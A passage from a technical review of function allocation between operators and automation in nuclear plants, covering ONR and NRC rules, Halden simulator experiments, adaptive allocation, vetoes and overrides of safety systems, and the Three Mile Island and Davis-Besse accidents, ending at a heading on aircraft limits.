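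In the slow case the operator succeeds with five minutes to spare, but an operator who is out of practice could lose those minutes to one overshoot. In the fast case the reactor shuts down while the operator is still diagnosing the failure. The better alarm saves five minutes, but the operator is still two minutes late, so avoiding the shutdown requires another change. The designer could, for example, have reactor power reduced automatically when the controller fails, so that less steam leaves. If this held the fall to 1 point a minute from the start, the operator would finish with 13 minutes to spare.

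Even the slow takeover would not satisfy the 30-minute rule for a safety case. Counting 30 minutes from the alarm and adding three for the action gives 38 minutes, but only 25 are available. The dutyholder can accept this because the automatic shutdown does not depend on the operator. The takeover protects production and avoids an unnecessary demand on the safety systems.

### Jobs worth doing

ONR asks inspectors to confirm that the allocation gives operators meaningful roles, which support situation awareness and promote engagement and job satisfaction. It also wants dutyholders to consider the whole job, because several functions that are manageable individually may fall to the same person at once. The 2025 guide adds that a person's role should not be merely to compensate for incomplete automation.

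A coherent role gives an operator a reason to keep track of the plant's condition. For example, one operator might be responsible for removing heat after a shutdown, which would include tracking the water supply, directing the workers who refill the tank, choosing the cooldown rate and approving each stage. Even if the computer moved every valve, this operator would still need to understand the whole task, unlike someone who only acknowledges alarms and approves unrelated steps.

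Bainbridge describes monitoring without skill as one of the worst kinds of job, very boring but with great responsibility. She knew of an automated plant where operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. She also cites a preliminary 1979 study by Ekkers and colleagues, in which operators' feeling of achievement correlated with controllable processes, good interfaces and a rich pattern of activities. These correlations do not establish that richer work caused the feeling or that it made plants safer.

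One objection to inventing work to occupy operators is that it creates new chances for error and may not hold their attention. Bainbridge provides some support for this. Managers have long made operators keep logs so that they will look at the instruments, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Making the computer fail artificially, to give operators something to catch, would teach them to distrust it. ONR warns of a related effect, in which the extra tasks become operators' main focus and they don't look at the automation until it prompts them.

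*Automating execution of surveillance procedures for NPP main control rooms* (2024) describes periodic tests of safety equipment in which operators check and note down readings that newer nuclear plants already display on screen. A computer can copy these readings with little loss to anyone's understanding. Deciding whether an odd result means a failing pump or a bad sensor is more worth leaving to operators, because it exercises the knowledge they would need in a fault.

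Bainbridge's proposal that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift is hard to judge. With three shifts a day, it would mean 1,095 sessions a year. If one session in 1,000 ended in a reactor shutdown that required auxiliary feedwater, practice would add about one demand a year to a system that otherwise starts once in five years. She said that plants where the idea was laughable must provide simulator practice instead. A primitive simulator can teach the basics of how a process behaves, but operators need an accurate one to learn fast reactions. No simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies instead of set responses. The most successful automation rarely needs operators to intervene, so it may require the greatest investment in training.

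### Safety actuation and routine control

The case for keeping operators engaged does not extend to having them start safety systems in fast faults. If the crew had to start auxiliary feedwater themselves, they would do it for real about once every five years, too rarely to build any skill. Some failures, including those in pressurised water reactors, develop within seconds and without warning, so even an operator already in control would have no useful knowledge of the plant's state to act on. Despite her concern about operators, Bainbridge therefore concludes that automatic response is necessary whatever it costs, and that nobody should build the plant if engineers cannot provide it and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

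Routine control is different because the operator usually has time to correct a mistake, and the protection system backs up both the operator and the controller. Keeping the operator engaged can then be a legitimate reason, alongside the other allocation criteria, for leaving a task partly manual. The 2024 paper on surveillance procedures describes a delicate balance in which operators lose their skill if there is too much automation and their workload becomes very hard to manage if there is too little.

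A planned cooldown is a good candidate for manual control. It happens about once a year, takes hours, and uses much of the equipment and knowledge that the crew would need after a loss of feedwater. The dutyholder could have operators choose the rate and control part of it by hand, rotating the work so that every crew gets a turn. It would first need to show that likely errors would leave time for recovery and would not place demands on the safety systems too often. The automatic protection would stay in service throughout.

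## What experiments show about degrees of automation and changing allocation

Leaving part of a cooldown to operators is based on the assumption that people who do more of the work cope better when the automation fails. Researchers have tested this assumption mainly with laboratory tasks, where it often holds. They have run far fewer tests with plant operators in realistic simulators, where the effect has been hard to find.

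### A trade-off in the laboratory

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* (2020), Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues describe a trade-off in which a higher degree of automation (DOA) improves performance and reduces workload while the automation works, but makes people do worse when it fails. Researchers call this expected pattern the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. Onnasch led a 2014 meta-analysis that tested the idea by pooling the results of 18 experiments.

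A system has a higher degree of automation if it does more at one stage of a job, or if it also takes over later stages. The researchers ranked the conditions in each experiment by degree of automation, starting with manual control. They then used Kendall's tau to calculate how consistently each measure rose or fell with the rank. A tau of +1 means the measure rose with every step up in automation, −1 means it fell with every step, and 0 means it had no consistent direction.

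| Measure | Average tau | With more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Main task, automation working | +0.51 | Better |
| Second task, automation working | +0.29 | Better |
| Main task, after people took over from failed automation | −0.34 | Worse |
| Second task, after people took over | 0 | No consistent change |
| Workload that people reported | −0.24 | Lower, but not statistically significant |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 | Worse |

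Tau describes how consistent an effect is, not how large it is, so −0.34 does not mean that performance fell by a third. The results behind the averages also vary widely. One of the clearest cases came from *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). People had to keep the values of a changing process on target, and tau was +0.91 while the automation worked and −0.82 after it failed. An experiment with air traffic controllers contributed zeros on every measure.

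The harm was most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. In the feedwater event, software that recommends which pipe to close would therefore be riskier than software that only ranks the possible causes of a leak. Choi and Kim put the decisive change one step later, when a procedure system performs actions instead of recommending them. If the meta-analysis is right, designers should already be careful with systems that only recommend actions, because an operator who receives a recommendation has less reason to study the evidence.

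The ranking works only when one system clearly automates more than another. It cannot compare a system that automates the whole diagnosis and none of the action with one that helps a little with both. None of the 18 experiments included such a pair, but designers often face this choice.

Even a well-established trade-off would not determine the best degree of automation. In a made-up example, a controller fails once in 1,000 uses, and the designers compare two versions over 100,000 uses.

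| | Low degree | High degree |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 99,900 uses when the controller works | 1% = 999 | 0.2% = 200 |
| Errors in the 100 uses when it fails | 20% = 20 | 60% = 60 |
| Total errors | 1,019 | 260 |
| Total cost if an error after a failure is 100 times as serious | 2,999 | 6,200 |

The high degree of automation produces about a quarter as many errors but twice the harm. If errors after a failure were only ten times as serious, the high degree would do less harm, with a total of 800 against 1,199. Designers therefore need to know how serious the consequences of a failure are, as well as the direction of the trade-off.

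### Tests in plant simulators

The Halden Reactor Project, an international research programme in Norway, has run most of the relevant experiments with nuclear operators. Its host, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE), has a laboratory with full-scope simulators, which reproduce a whole plant and its controls. According to IFE, professional crews operate the simulated plants while researchers watch from a gallery.

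*Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018) reanalysed four studies from the programme. In one, from 2009, automation took a plant from a cold start to 50 per cent power. The operators, who had never worked with automation that controlled the whole plant, helped when something failed. The researchers used task performance, situation awareness, video, interviews and the judgement of an observing process expert to look for moments when operators had lost touch with the process. They classed 127 cases as in the loop and 17 as probably out of it. After experts examined the 17, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the expected loss of performance had not occurred. The experiment varied displays, staffing and difficulty but not how much was automated, so it could not show whether the operators would have done better with less automation.

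In a 1998 study, two process experts and a nuclear engineer classified six realistic scenarios as high or low in automation. Jamieson and Skraaning later tried to reproduce the classifications from records of how often and how long controllers, protection systems and other devices were active. They could get almost any classification, depending on the formula. This supports their objection to using levels of automation in design, since a researcher who cannot measure the level of a real task cannot easily predict the effects of that level.

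The other two studies, from 2002, tested computerised procedures. In the first, run on a simulator belonging to the French utility EDF, routine work was more efficient with automated procedures (F(2,10) = 6.80, p < 0.014). The degree of automation had no detectable effect on workload, situation awareness or performance after a failure. The participants worked alone and did not have to use the procedure system. Jamieson and Skraaning describe them in one place as mostly engineers and in another as licensed operators, so it is uncertain how far the result applies to a real crew.

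The second procedure experiment is the most important. It appears to be the one that Jamieson and Skraaning published in full in 2020 as evidence against the lumberjack effect. Licensed operators worked in crews on a full-scope simulator, with a manual condition and three degrees of procedure automation. According to Wickens and colleagues, there were eight crews in each condition. The crews tested a pressure relief system, and at some point a valve failed to close.

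| Measure | With more procedure automation | Test statistic | Reported effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response time | No detectable effect | Not given | Not given |
| Task performance | No detectable effect | Not given | Not given |
| Workload | No detectable effect | Not given | Not given |
| Situation awareness | Better | F(3,63) = 2.68, p = 0.05 | 0.30 |
| Operators' own ratings of being out of the loop | Worse | F(3,63) = 5.12, p < 0.01 | 0.20 |
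| Ratings of cooperation with the automation | Differed between conditions | F(3,63) = 14.69, p = 0.01 | 0.41 |

The last two effect sizes match partial eta squared, which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that the automation accounts for after other known differences are removed. Recalculating it from the test statistic for the out-of-the-loop ratings gives 3 × 5.12 = 15.36, and 15.36 ÷ (15.36 + 63) = 0.20. The same calculation for situation awareness gives 0.11 rather than the reported 0.30, so one of the figures for that measure is probably wrong. The routine benefit in the first procedure experiment comes out at 0.58, which is large but based on a very small sample.

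The improvement in situation awareness is therefore a borderline result. The lack of measurable harm to task performance challenges the lumberjack effect more. In the full paper, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the model "has little to offer designers of complex human–machine systems".

### Why the results may differ

Wickens and colleagues reply that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns people whose automation has failed. In the experiment the valve failed, but the procedure system, as far as they can tell, kept working. Better automation might well help a crew manage a broken valve. For a proper test, they would have wanted the procedure system to break down or recommend a wrong step.

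Wickens and colleagues also question the measure of situation awareness, which asked operators how important various plant readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. The full paper also states that the experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show both sides of the trade-off. Finally, they object that the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack effect and that Jamieson and Skraaning gave those ratings too little weight. Jamieson and Skraaning defend the awareness measure, saying that it responded to changes of scenario and that similar methods at Halden had detected expected effects in other experiments.

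In *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024), Skraaning and Jamieson argue that definitions of automation failure can be too narrow or too broad to explain how people perform. Skraaning sets out their classification, which has four groups, in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (2024). The examples below apply it to feedwater.

| Group | Example |
|---|---|
| Elementary failure | A level controller loses power or has a programming error |
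| Systemic failure | The controller works as designed but hides a leak by adding more water |
| Breakdown between people and automation | The controller changes mode without the operator noticing |
| Human or organisational error | Someone enters the wrong target, or the operator has had too little training |

If a procedure system did not detect the stuck valve and continued towards its goal, Skraaning and Jamieson could count this as a systemic failure, but Wickens and colleagues would still want a test in which the system itself failed. An experimenter needs the narrower definition to isolate what caused a drop in performance. A dutyholder needs the broader one because they have to consider every way the combination of plant, automation and crew can go wrong.

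The classification has critics. Chiou (2024), in *Failing to Grasp our Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, points to the limits of the concept as system boundaries expand, and favours keeping several definitions. van Paassen, Landman and colleagues (2024), in *Framing Automation and Human Error*, propose a complementary classification based on whether the work involves skill, rules or knowledge. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should mainly ensure that the interface conveys what the automation is doing, whether it has failed or is performing as designed. This is good advice in the case of the controller that hides a leak, because the crew needs the same information whatever the failure is called.

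Differences between participants may matter as much as differences between failures. Wickens and colleagues concede that the meta-analysis contained few studies of real operators in complex settings. A student who has just learned a laboratory task may know little about it beyond what the automation shows, whereas a licensed operator has years of training in how the plant behaves and could notice from the steam pressure that a valve is open. Four of the pooled studies used soldiers, pilots or air traffic controllers, and Jamieson and Skraaning find no consistent trade-off in these either. Wickens and colleagues object that the Halden researchers scrutinized the studies that supported the effect more closely than those that did not.

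A whole plant also gives people more chances to recover than a single task does. If the procedure system misses something, an alarm may sound or a colleague at another board may see it. But crews do not always have this protection. The operators Roth and O'Hara observed lost track of a computerised procedure because their supervisor could run it alone.

Small samples could hide a real effect. If crews missed a fault 10 per cent of the time under manual control and 30 per cent of the time with high automation, the crews with high automation would still miss no more faults than the manual crews in about 24 per cent of experiments with eight crews in each condition. The Halden experiment was probably more sensitive than this example suggests, because response times and performance scores reveal more than a count of misses, but it still cannot establish that the effect is zero.

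Another possibility is that the automation in the simulators never went far enough to cause harm. The 2014 meta-analysis allowed for harm that stays flat up to some threshold and then rises, and Jamieson and Skraaning suggest this as one explanation for the results of the first procedure experiment. An experiment that lasts days also cannot show what happens to skills over years, which was one of Bainbridge's main concerns. Operators may also watch a new system closely because they do not yet trust it.

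The evidence does not establish that less automation makes nuclear crews safer in a failure as a general rule, or that the laboratory trade-off disappears in a control room. A dutyholder that relies on operators to take over should test its own crews with its own automation. The tests should include a controller that stops, one that gives wrong advice and one that conceals a plant fault.

Halden researchers have begun experiments of this kind. In October 2024, Skraaning described a small laboratory where single operators run one simulated small reactor while systemic automation failures occur. The researchers want to measure how the failures affect people and safety, then test ways of helping the operators. He gave no results. Because participants work alone, the experiments will not show how much a crew would help.

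### Showing what the automation is doing

A display that shows the automation's activity might lessen the consequences of a failure without reducing automation. Britt, Skjerve and colleagues (2002), in *Human-centered automation experimental studies of two human-machine interface designs*, tested this at Halden with licensed operators on a full-scale simulator. The operators handled two types of automation malfunction using one of two interfaces. One interface showed the automation's activity explicitly in graphics and words, while the other left operators to infer it. The first experiment showed no clear effect but suggested changes to the design. In the second, the interface had a clear effect on how well people and automation performed together.

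*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) analysed three full-scope experiments with licensed crews. Two covered automation at the level of individual components, such as controllers and interlocks, and making its activity visible had the expected benefits. In the third, where automation carried out procedures and had its own displays, the benefits did not appear. The group has reanalysed many older Halden experiments, so some of these data may overlap with those from 2002, and the studies may not be independent confirmations.

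The difference between components and procedures matters to designers, and it may come from their displays. A feedwater controller's display can give a direct clue to a leak, but a procedure system's display may show only a list of completed steps, which an operator can read without learning anything about the plant. Other explanations are possible, and a better procedure display might work.

"Transparency" is a confusing word in a specification because it has two opposite meanings, as Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020) point out in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*. Human factors specialists use it for automation whose workings people can see, while engineers in fields such as remote control and computer networks use it for technology that people see through, as if it were not there. Boeing chose the second kind for the flight control function involved in the two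 737 MAX accidents, so that the function would work unseen. A designer who asks for a "transparent" controller should therefore state what the operator must be able to see.

Skraaning and colleagues also reviewed tests of the leading model for showing the reasoning of automated agents, developed by US military researchers. More transparency improved task performance inconsistently and had little or no effect on situation awareness. Designers have reasonable evidence for displaying what a controller is doing to a valve, but much weaker evidence that displaying an agent's reasoning will keep people informed.

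### Changing the allocation during operation

The experiments so far compare fixed allocations. A designer could instead let the automation do more when the crew is busy and less when the crew has time to practise. O'Hara and Higgins (2020) reviewed this approach, called adaptive allocation, for the NRC in *Adaptive Automation*.

The designer has to choose what triggers the change. The examples below concern control of feedwater flow.

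| Trigger | Example | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Operator's request | The operator gives the flow to the controller while dealing with a leak | A busy operator may not think to ask |
| Plant event | The controller takes the flow whenever the reactor shuts down | A false signal or an unforeseen event may cause the wrong allocation |
| Workload measure | The controller takes the flow when heart rate, or the number of alarms and actions, passes a limit | A confused operator may look calm, and a fit one may look relaxed |
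| Model of performance | Software compares the operator's adjustments with those it expects | An operator with a good reason to depart from the model appears to be making an error |

The designer must also decide whether the operator or the automation has authority to change the allocation. If only the operator can switch, the operator always knows about the change but has to make another decision at a busy time. If the automation can switch by itself, it can help an overloaded operator but may do so when help is unwelcome. It can also propose the change and wait for approval, which takes time and attention. Joe and colleagues point out that people can give automation the authority to act but always keep the responsibility. An operator should therefore not become responsible for a task without knowing it. A reasonable design might let the controller take over the flow without approval in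 some conditions but require an operator to accept the task before the controller gives it back.

Changes in allocation can cause three problems even if every component works. In mode confusion, the operator is mistaken about who is doing what. For example, the controller may have returned flow control to manual while the operator was reading a message, so that nobody is adjusting the flow. A surprise occurs when the operator knows about the change but has no time to prepare. The third problem is that the operator may take over without understanding the state of the system. If a controller has been compensating for a leak, for instance, the operator may not know why the valve is nearly fully open. O'Hara and Higgins find that adaptive systems work better when they follow the etiquette of human crew members. A colleague would normally wait for a pause before handing over a task and mention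 that the valve was open unusually far.

Oscillation is the third problem, and a designer can calculate when it will occur. Suppose workload is measured from 0 to 100 and controlling the flow adds 20 points. The controller takes over this task when workload exceeds 70 and returns it when workload falls below 60. At a workload of 72, the controller takes over and workload falls to 52. Because this is below 60, the controller returns the task, workload rises to 72, and the cycle repeats. The gap between the limits must exceed the workload of the task to prevent this. If the controller returned the task only below 45, workload would then rise to at most 65, which is under the upper limit. The designer could also require each allocation to last for a minimum time, because workload estimates fluctuate.

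The evidence on adaptive automation is encouraging but limited. O'Hara and Higgins reviewed the literature, consulted specialists and visited a nuclear plant designer developing adaptive systems. They found that such systems generally improved task performance and operators' understanding of the automation. A smaller body of research suggested that operators were also better at recognising and recovering from automation failures. In one experiment, adaptable automation, which lets people choose the level themselves, improved normal performance more than a fixed intermediate level did, but there was still a trade-off with performance after a failure.

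O'Hara and Higgins report that standards accept adaptive automation as an option, but that few guidelines cover how to allocate functions with it or design its main features. The NRC published their review as a research letter, which is not regulatory guidance. Five years later, Dickerson and colleagues still counted adaptive allocation among the gaps in the NRC's guidance. At least one designer was therefore building adaptive systems before reviewers had adequate criteria for assessing them.

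### Why safety actuation should stay fixed

These findings don't make a good case for changing who starts a safety system in a fast fault. The auxiliary feedwater pumps have to start within a minute whether the crew is busy or idle, so a measure of workload is irrelevant to who starts them. A changing allocation would also make the trigger that switches control part of the safety system. If that trigger failed, the pumps might be in manual when the plant needed them.

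Suppose fixed automatic protection fails once in 10,000 demands. An adaptive version wrongly leaves the start to the crew once in 1,000 demands, and the crew misses the one-minute limit in 20 per cent of those cases. This adds 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or two failures in 10,000 demands. The adaptive version therefore triples the failure rate to three in 10,000, with no benefit to the plant.

Changing allocation during operation would also make testing harder. If four safety functions could each be manual or automatic, there would be sixteen possible combinations, plus the transitions between them. The dutyholder would have to show that the plant was protected in every combination. It would also have to show that the trigger for changing allocation worked during a serious fault, when stress and alarms make workload hardest to measure and a wrong allocation matters most.

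The allocation of support functions can change more freely if the crew has time to notice and correct a poor allocation. Software could take over routine record-keeping during a busy period, show more guidance when an operator asks for it, or control the flow during a long cooldown while the operator investigates a leak. The designer would still have to show who has each task, keep a simple manual option, and make sure that a failed change cannot disable the automatic protection. If the trigger for a change in allocation then fails, the crew may have more work, but the pumps will still start when the water level falls.

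## Who may start, block, override or reset an automatic action

If the auxiliary feedwater pumps start automatically, designers must still decide what operators may do to them before, during and after the start. Under ONR's basic rule, in paragraph 404 of the 2014 SAPs, operators should be able to start safety functions, but the design should ensure that they "cannot negate a correct safety system action". Operators should also be able to do whatever is necessary in circumstances that might threaten safety. ONR keeps the same wording in principle EDS.11 of the 2026 draft.

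The rule is asymmetric because the two mistakes usually have very different consequences. An operator who starts the pumps unnecessarily may cool the reactor too fast, but can correct this by reducing the flow. An operator who stops them while the steam generators are boiling dry takes away the reactor's cooling. Even a careful crew could do a lot of harm if it were allowed to stop the pumps. For example, if the automatic protection failed once in 10,000 demands and crews wrongly stopped it once in 1,000, the crews would cause ten times as many failures as the equipment.

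In its guide on early initiation, ONR applies the rule to the first 30 minutes of a fault. Operators should not be able to disable or moderate a working safety system while the protection signal that requires it is still present. Turning pumps down, for example, can do as much harm as turning them off. Operators may act early for commercial reasons, such as limiting the length of a shutdown, but the dutyholder must show that these actions cannot defeat working protection.

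### From threshold to manual control

Suppose the steam generators normally run at a water level of 50 per cent, the pumps start when the level falls to 25 per cent, and the safety analysis assumes they start by 20 per cent. If a sensor reads 2 points too high, the pumps start at a true level of 23 per cent, still 3 points above the level assumed in the analysis. Designers could have the pumps start at 45 per cent instead, but an ordinary swing in the level might then start them. NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Conformance to IEEE Std. 603* (2007) has reviewers check both the margin between the starting level and the safety analysis limit and the margin between the starting level and normal operation. IEEE 603, written by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, is the main US standard for nuclear safety systems.

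An automatic pump start should not depend on a single sensor. In a common arrangement, four separate channels each measure the water level, and the pumps start when any two read low. A single faulty channel can then neither start the pumps nor prevent them from starting. ONR also wants the most important protection systems to detect a fault in more than one way, preferably by measuring different things, such as water level and coolant temperature.

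Once two channels agree, the start signal latches and stays on even if the readings recover. American engineers call this "seal-in". Without it, the pumps would stop as soon as the level rose above 25 per cent, start again when it fell, and perhaps repeat the cycle until a motor failed. The NRC allows a short delay before the signal latches, provided the system still responds in time, so that the equipment can confirm that the command is valid.

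The action then has to run to completion. An older standard, IEEE 279, quoted in NRC (1999), defines a protective function as covering everything from sensing the plant's condition to completing the protective action. By this definition, a system that signals the pumps to start but delivers no water has not performed its function. IEEE 603 allows operators to intervene deliberately, so its completion rule mainly guards against an action that stops by itself or by accident. ONR's rule is stricter because it covers deliberate intervention too.

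A manual start should work in the same way. *Manual Initiation of Protective Actions*, a guide from the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission (the NRC's predecessor), calls for a manual start that uses as little equipment as possible and goes to completion once begun. No single failure in the manual, automatic or shared parts should prevent the protective action from starting. This also makes the manual start a useful backup if the software fails.

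After an automatic action, ONR wants operators to have direct confirmation that the system has operated. It also wants them to learn whether the plant has exceeded a limit beyond which the system has not been shown to work. For auxiliary feedwater, the water in the storage tank might be too hot, or its level too low, for the pumps.

The system should not reset itself, even if the original fault disappears. ONR's *Safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors, calls for a manual reset under administrative control and for a record of what caused the start. IEEE 603 requires a separate, deliberate action to return the pumps and valves to normal after the start signal clears. The NRC says that when power returns to a computer-based system, the restart should not move equipment out of its preset failure position unless a valid safety signal requires it. Otherwise, operators should make the change,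 following a procedure.

Operators regain full control of the pumps only after the reset. They can then regulate the flow by hand or with a controller, as they would in any long cooldown.

### Switching protection off

Protection sometimes has to be out of service, for instance while a technician calibrates a sensor. ONR warns that plants use the terms for this inconsistently, and what one plant calls a veto another calls a bypass. It offers the definitions below to aid understanding. The examples are illustrative.

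| Term | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interlock | Automatically prevents an action until conditions are safe | Long-term cooling valves stay shut while reactor pressure is high |
| Permissive | Does the same job, sometimes with more complex logic | Automatic cooldown starts only if pressure, levels and pumps are all satisfactory |
| Veto | Suspends equipment temporarily for planned work | A technician takes one level channel out of service |
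| Inhibit | Works like a veto, but applies automatically in a certain operating state | The low-level start is off while the steam generators are empty for inspection |
| Bypass | Sends the signal round a piece of equipment | A substitute signal replaces a failed amplifier |
| Override | Lets a person stop an automatic action by hand | An operator stops the pumps after they have started |

Designers should build in a way to apply a veto, so that staff don't have to improvise one with loose wires. ONR suggests a different key for each function, a display that keeps operators aware of every veto, and an independent check by someone with authority to halt the work. A veto should be as short as possible, with a time limit that the equipment enforces where practicable. It should apply to a single channel and never to the final pump or valve, where it would cancel the votes of all the channels.

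ONR also rules out a veto that leaves a system needing every remaining channel to agree. The table shows why, assuming that each level channel misses low water once in 100 demands and that the channels fail independently.

| Channels | Votes needed to start | Missed demands | Can one false reading start the pumps? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four working | 2 of 4 | 4 in a million | No |
| One vetoed | 2 of 3 | 3 in 10,000 | No |
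| Two vetoed | 2 of 2 | 2 in 100 | No |
| One out of service but set to read low | 1 of the other 3 | 1 in a million | Yes |

The first veto makes a missed demand about 75 times more likely, and the second makes it about a further 67 times more likely. Setting the idle channel to read low avoids this loss but exposes the plant to false starts. Real channels share some causes of failure, such as a calibration error, so the true figures for the better arrangements would be worse.

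In the 2014 SAPs, ONR wants dutyholders to avoid vetoes and to permit only one of several parallel sub-systems to be out of service at any time. The draft is more flexible. Under EDS.20, ONR wants vetoes "controlled", and lets the dutyholder justify in the safety case how many sub-systems may be out of service and for how long. A dutyholder could therefore argue for having two out at once, but the third row of the table shows how much it would have to explain.

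Some protection has to be off in normal operation. A system that starts emergency injection at low reactor pressure would do so during every start-up, while pressure is still rising, so operators use what IEEE 603 calls an operating bypass. The NRC interprets the standard to mean that operators may act to prevent an unnecessary start, but that the equipment must remove the bypass automatically when conditions require, with no role for the operators. This prevents a busy crew from forgetting the bypass and leaving it in place at full power.

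An operator who could not stop the pumps could still defeat them by lowering the start level from 25 per cent to 5 per cent. Under both editions of ONR's SAPs, however, nobody should be able to change a safety system's configuration, logic or data except through secure maintenance equipment under strict administrative control.

ONR distrusts overrides most, because their safety usually depends on the operator having understood the situation. In its guide on safety systems, ONR says that overrides should not be available as part of a safety system, but then sets conditions for using them. Nobody should be able to override a system that shuts a reactor down or keeps it shut down. Overriding a system that cools the plant or contains radioactive material should be possible only when there is demonstrably no other way to avoid something worse. The two passages are hard to reconcile, but in practice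 the first is probably the normal expectation and the second is the test for an exception. ONR has planned a major update of the guide, which would be a good opportunity to clarify this.

In the US, the 1991 edition of IEEE 603 applies to designs submitted since May 1999, while older plants may follow earlier standards. NRC's draft *Guidance for the Power, Instrumentation, and Control Portions of Safety Systems* (December 2025) supports a rule change that would add the 2018 edition.

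### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its main feedwater. The emergency feedwater pumps started automatically, but someone had left valves closed between the pumps and the steam generators, and the crew did not find them for eight minutes. As the reactor circuit heated up, a relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room indicated only that the valve had received the command to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve was shut.

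About two minutes after the event began, falling pressure started the high-pressure injection pumps, which force cold water into the reactor circuit. But the water level was rising in the pressuriser, the tank that keeps the circuit under pressure. Operators had learned in training never to let this tank fill completely, because they would then lose control of the pressure. Within about five minutes of the start, they had stopped one injection pump and cut back the flow from the other. The reactor circuit was losing water through the stuck valve, but steam forming elsewhere in it kept the pressuriser level high. Nobody shut off the leak for more than two hours, and about half the core melted. The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that it would have been a minor incident if the emergency cooling had stayed on.

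ONR's rule would have prevented this mistake. The pressure stayed below the level that had started the injection, so a design that kept the pumps at full flow while the signal persisted would have kept the core covered. If the operators had been right about the pressuriser, the same design would have filled it and pushed water out through the relief valves, possibly damaging them. That outcome would be bad, but much less serious than losing the core.

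The case also raises a question about the time limit in ONR's 2024 guide, which bars operators from moderating a working system "during the 30-minute period". Paragraph 404 has no time limit. A crew that cut back injection after 31 minutes, with the pressure still low, would comply with that sentence of the guide but still defeat a correct safety action. Designers would do better to unlock the controls based on the state of the plant rather than the time elapsed.

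After the accident, the NRC took a similar approach in its instructions to plants of comparable design. Operators were to leave injection running until, among other conditions, the reactor water was at least 50 °F (28 °C) below its boiling point. They could still stop the pumps, but now had to base the decision on a measurement that would reveal the danger. US regulations also came to require automatic indication of safety systems that are bypassed or inoperable, which the NRC traces to its action plan after Three Mile Island.

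### Davis-Besse

Six years later, on 9 June 1985, the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio also lost its main feedwater. An operator saw the steam generator levels falling and decided to start auxiliary feedwater by hand at almost the moment it was due to start automatically. ONR's rule permits this kind of early action. But the operator mistakenly pressed the two buttons for low steam pressure instead of the two for low water level.

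Low steam pressure suggests a broken steam pipe, and the right response to a break is to stop feeding the damaged steam generator, because the water would boil away through the break and cool the reactor too fast. The protection system therefore cut off auxiliary feedwater to both steam generators. The crew recognised the mistake and reset the system within about a minute, but the valves did not reopen, and both auxiliary pumps had shut down because their turbines were running too fast. Operators had to go to the equipment and restore it by hand. The steam generators received no useful feedwater for about 12 minutes, but the core was not damaged.

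At Davis-Besse, the operator started one safety action, and it blocked another. Paragraph 404 treats starting and negating as opposites, but a single button can start one action and negate another. Designers should therefore apply the rule to functions such as removing heat, and check whether any manual start can defeat another function the plant needs. An interlock at Davis-Besse could have prevented the operator from cutting off the second steam generator after the first. Even if both steam pipes had really broken, feeding one generator would probably have been better than feeding neither. A clearer panel would also have helped, for example one with separate, differently shaped controls for sending water and for cutting it off.

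The completion rule applies to mistaken commands as well as correct ones, and a reset does not necessarily reverse a command's effects. A designer who allows manual starts should test recovery from a mistaken start, including whether the valves will reopen against the pressure that may be present.

### When the automatic action is wrong

In paragraph 404, "correct" could mean correct for the signal or correct for the plant. ONR leans towards the first meaning, since its guide describes a system as responding correctly if a current demand exists. Equipment can enforce only the first meaning because it responds only to signals. If two level channels falsely read low, the pumps will start and the controls will lock as they would in a real fault.

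Even a true signal can produce the wrong action. ONR illustrates this with a car seat belt whose buckle is most likely to fail closed, which is safe in a collision but dangerous if the car then catches fire. Similarly, emergency injection is necessary while the reactor circuit is leaking, but pumps left running after someone closes the leak will eventually fill the pressuriser.

Designers first try to prevent false signals with voting and diverse measurements. They can also add a delay. If electrical interference lasts less than a second, requiring a level signal to persist for five seconds filters it out and still leaves the pumps 55 seconds of their one-minute limit. A reactor shutdown that must happen within two seconds leaves no time for such a delay.

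Locking the controls is a problem if the lock lasts longer than the plant can tolerate a false action. If the pressuriser has 20 cubic metres of free space and unnecessary injection adds one cubic metre a minute, it will be full after 20 minutes. If a false signal persisted and kept the controls locked for 30 minutes, the pressuriser would fill ten minutes before the crew could stop the injection. The designer could install a larger pressuriser, use smaller pumps, or let the crew stop injection once independent measurements show that the circuit is full and well below boiling. The last approach is used in many reactors designed by the American company Westinghouse. The crew can reset the injection signal after about a minute, but procedures specify the conditions for stopping the pumps.

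ONR's rule leaves room for operators to override an automatic action, because it also lets them deal with circumstances that might prejudice safety. WENRA likewise requires that the protection system not prevent operators from taking correct actions in design basis accidents. But the Three Mile Island operators also thought they were taking a correct action. If a lock prevents operators from overriding the automation, the crew must be able to check the conditions for releasing it with instruments other than the ones that may have misled them.

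Designers must also choose what the protection system does when part of it fails. The NRC expects a system that shuts down the reactor to do so if the system itself fails. Injection, feedwater and similar functions should go to a preset state, often leaving the equipment as it is, because starting these systems by mistake can also be harmful. Operators should still be able to start protection by hand if the computer fails.

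Too many false actions also affect the operators. Suppose the pumps start by mistake twice a year and in a real fault once in five years. Ten of every 11 starts will be false, so a crew that assumes a start is false will usually be right. ONR warns that such experience can erode operators' belief that a safety action is a response to something real. The more false starts a plant has, the more its crew will be tempted to stop the pumps, and the more the plant will need the rule against doing so. Reducing false starts therefore helps make the rule acceptable to the crew.

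### Hard and soft limits in aircraft

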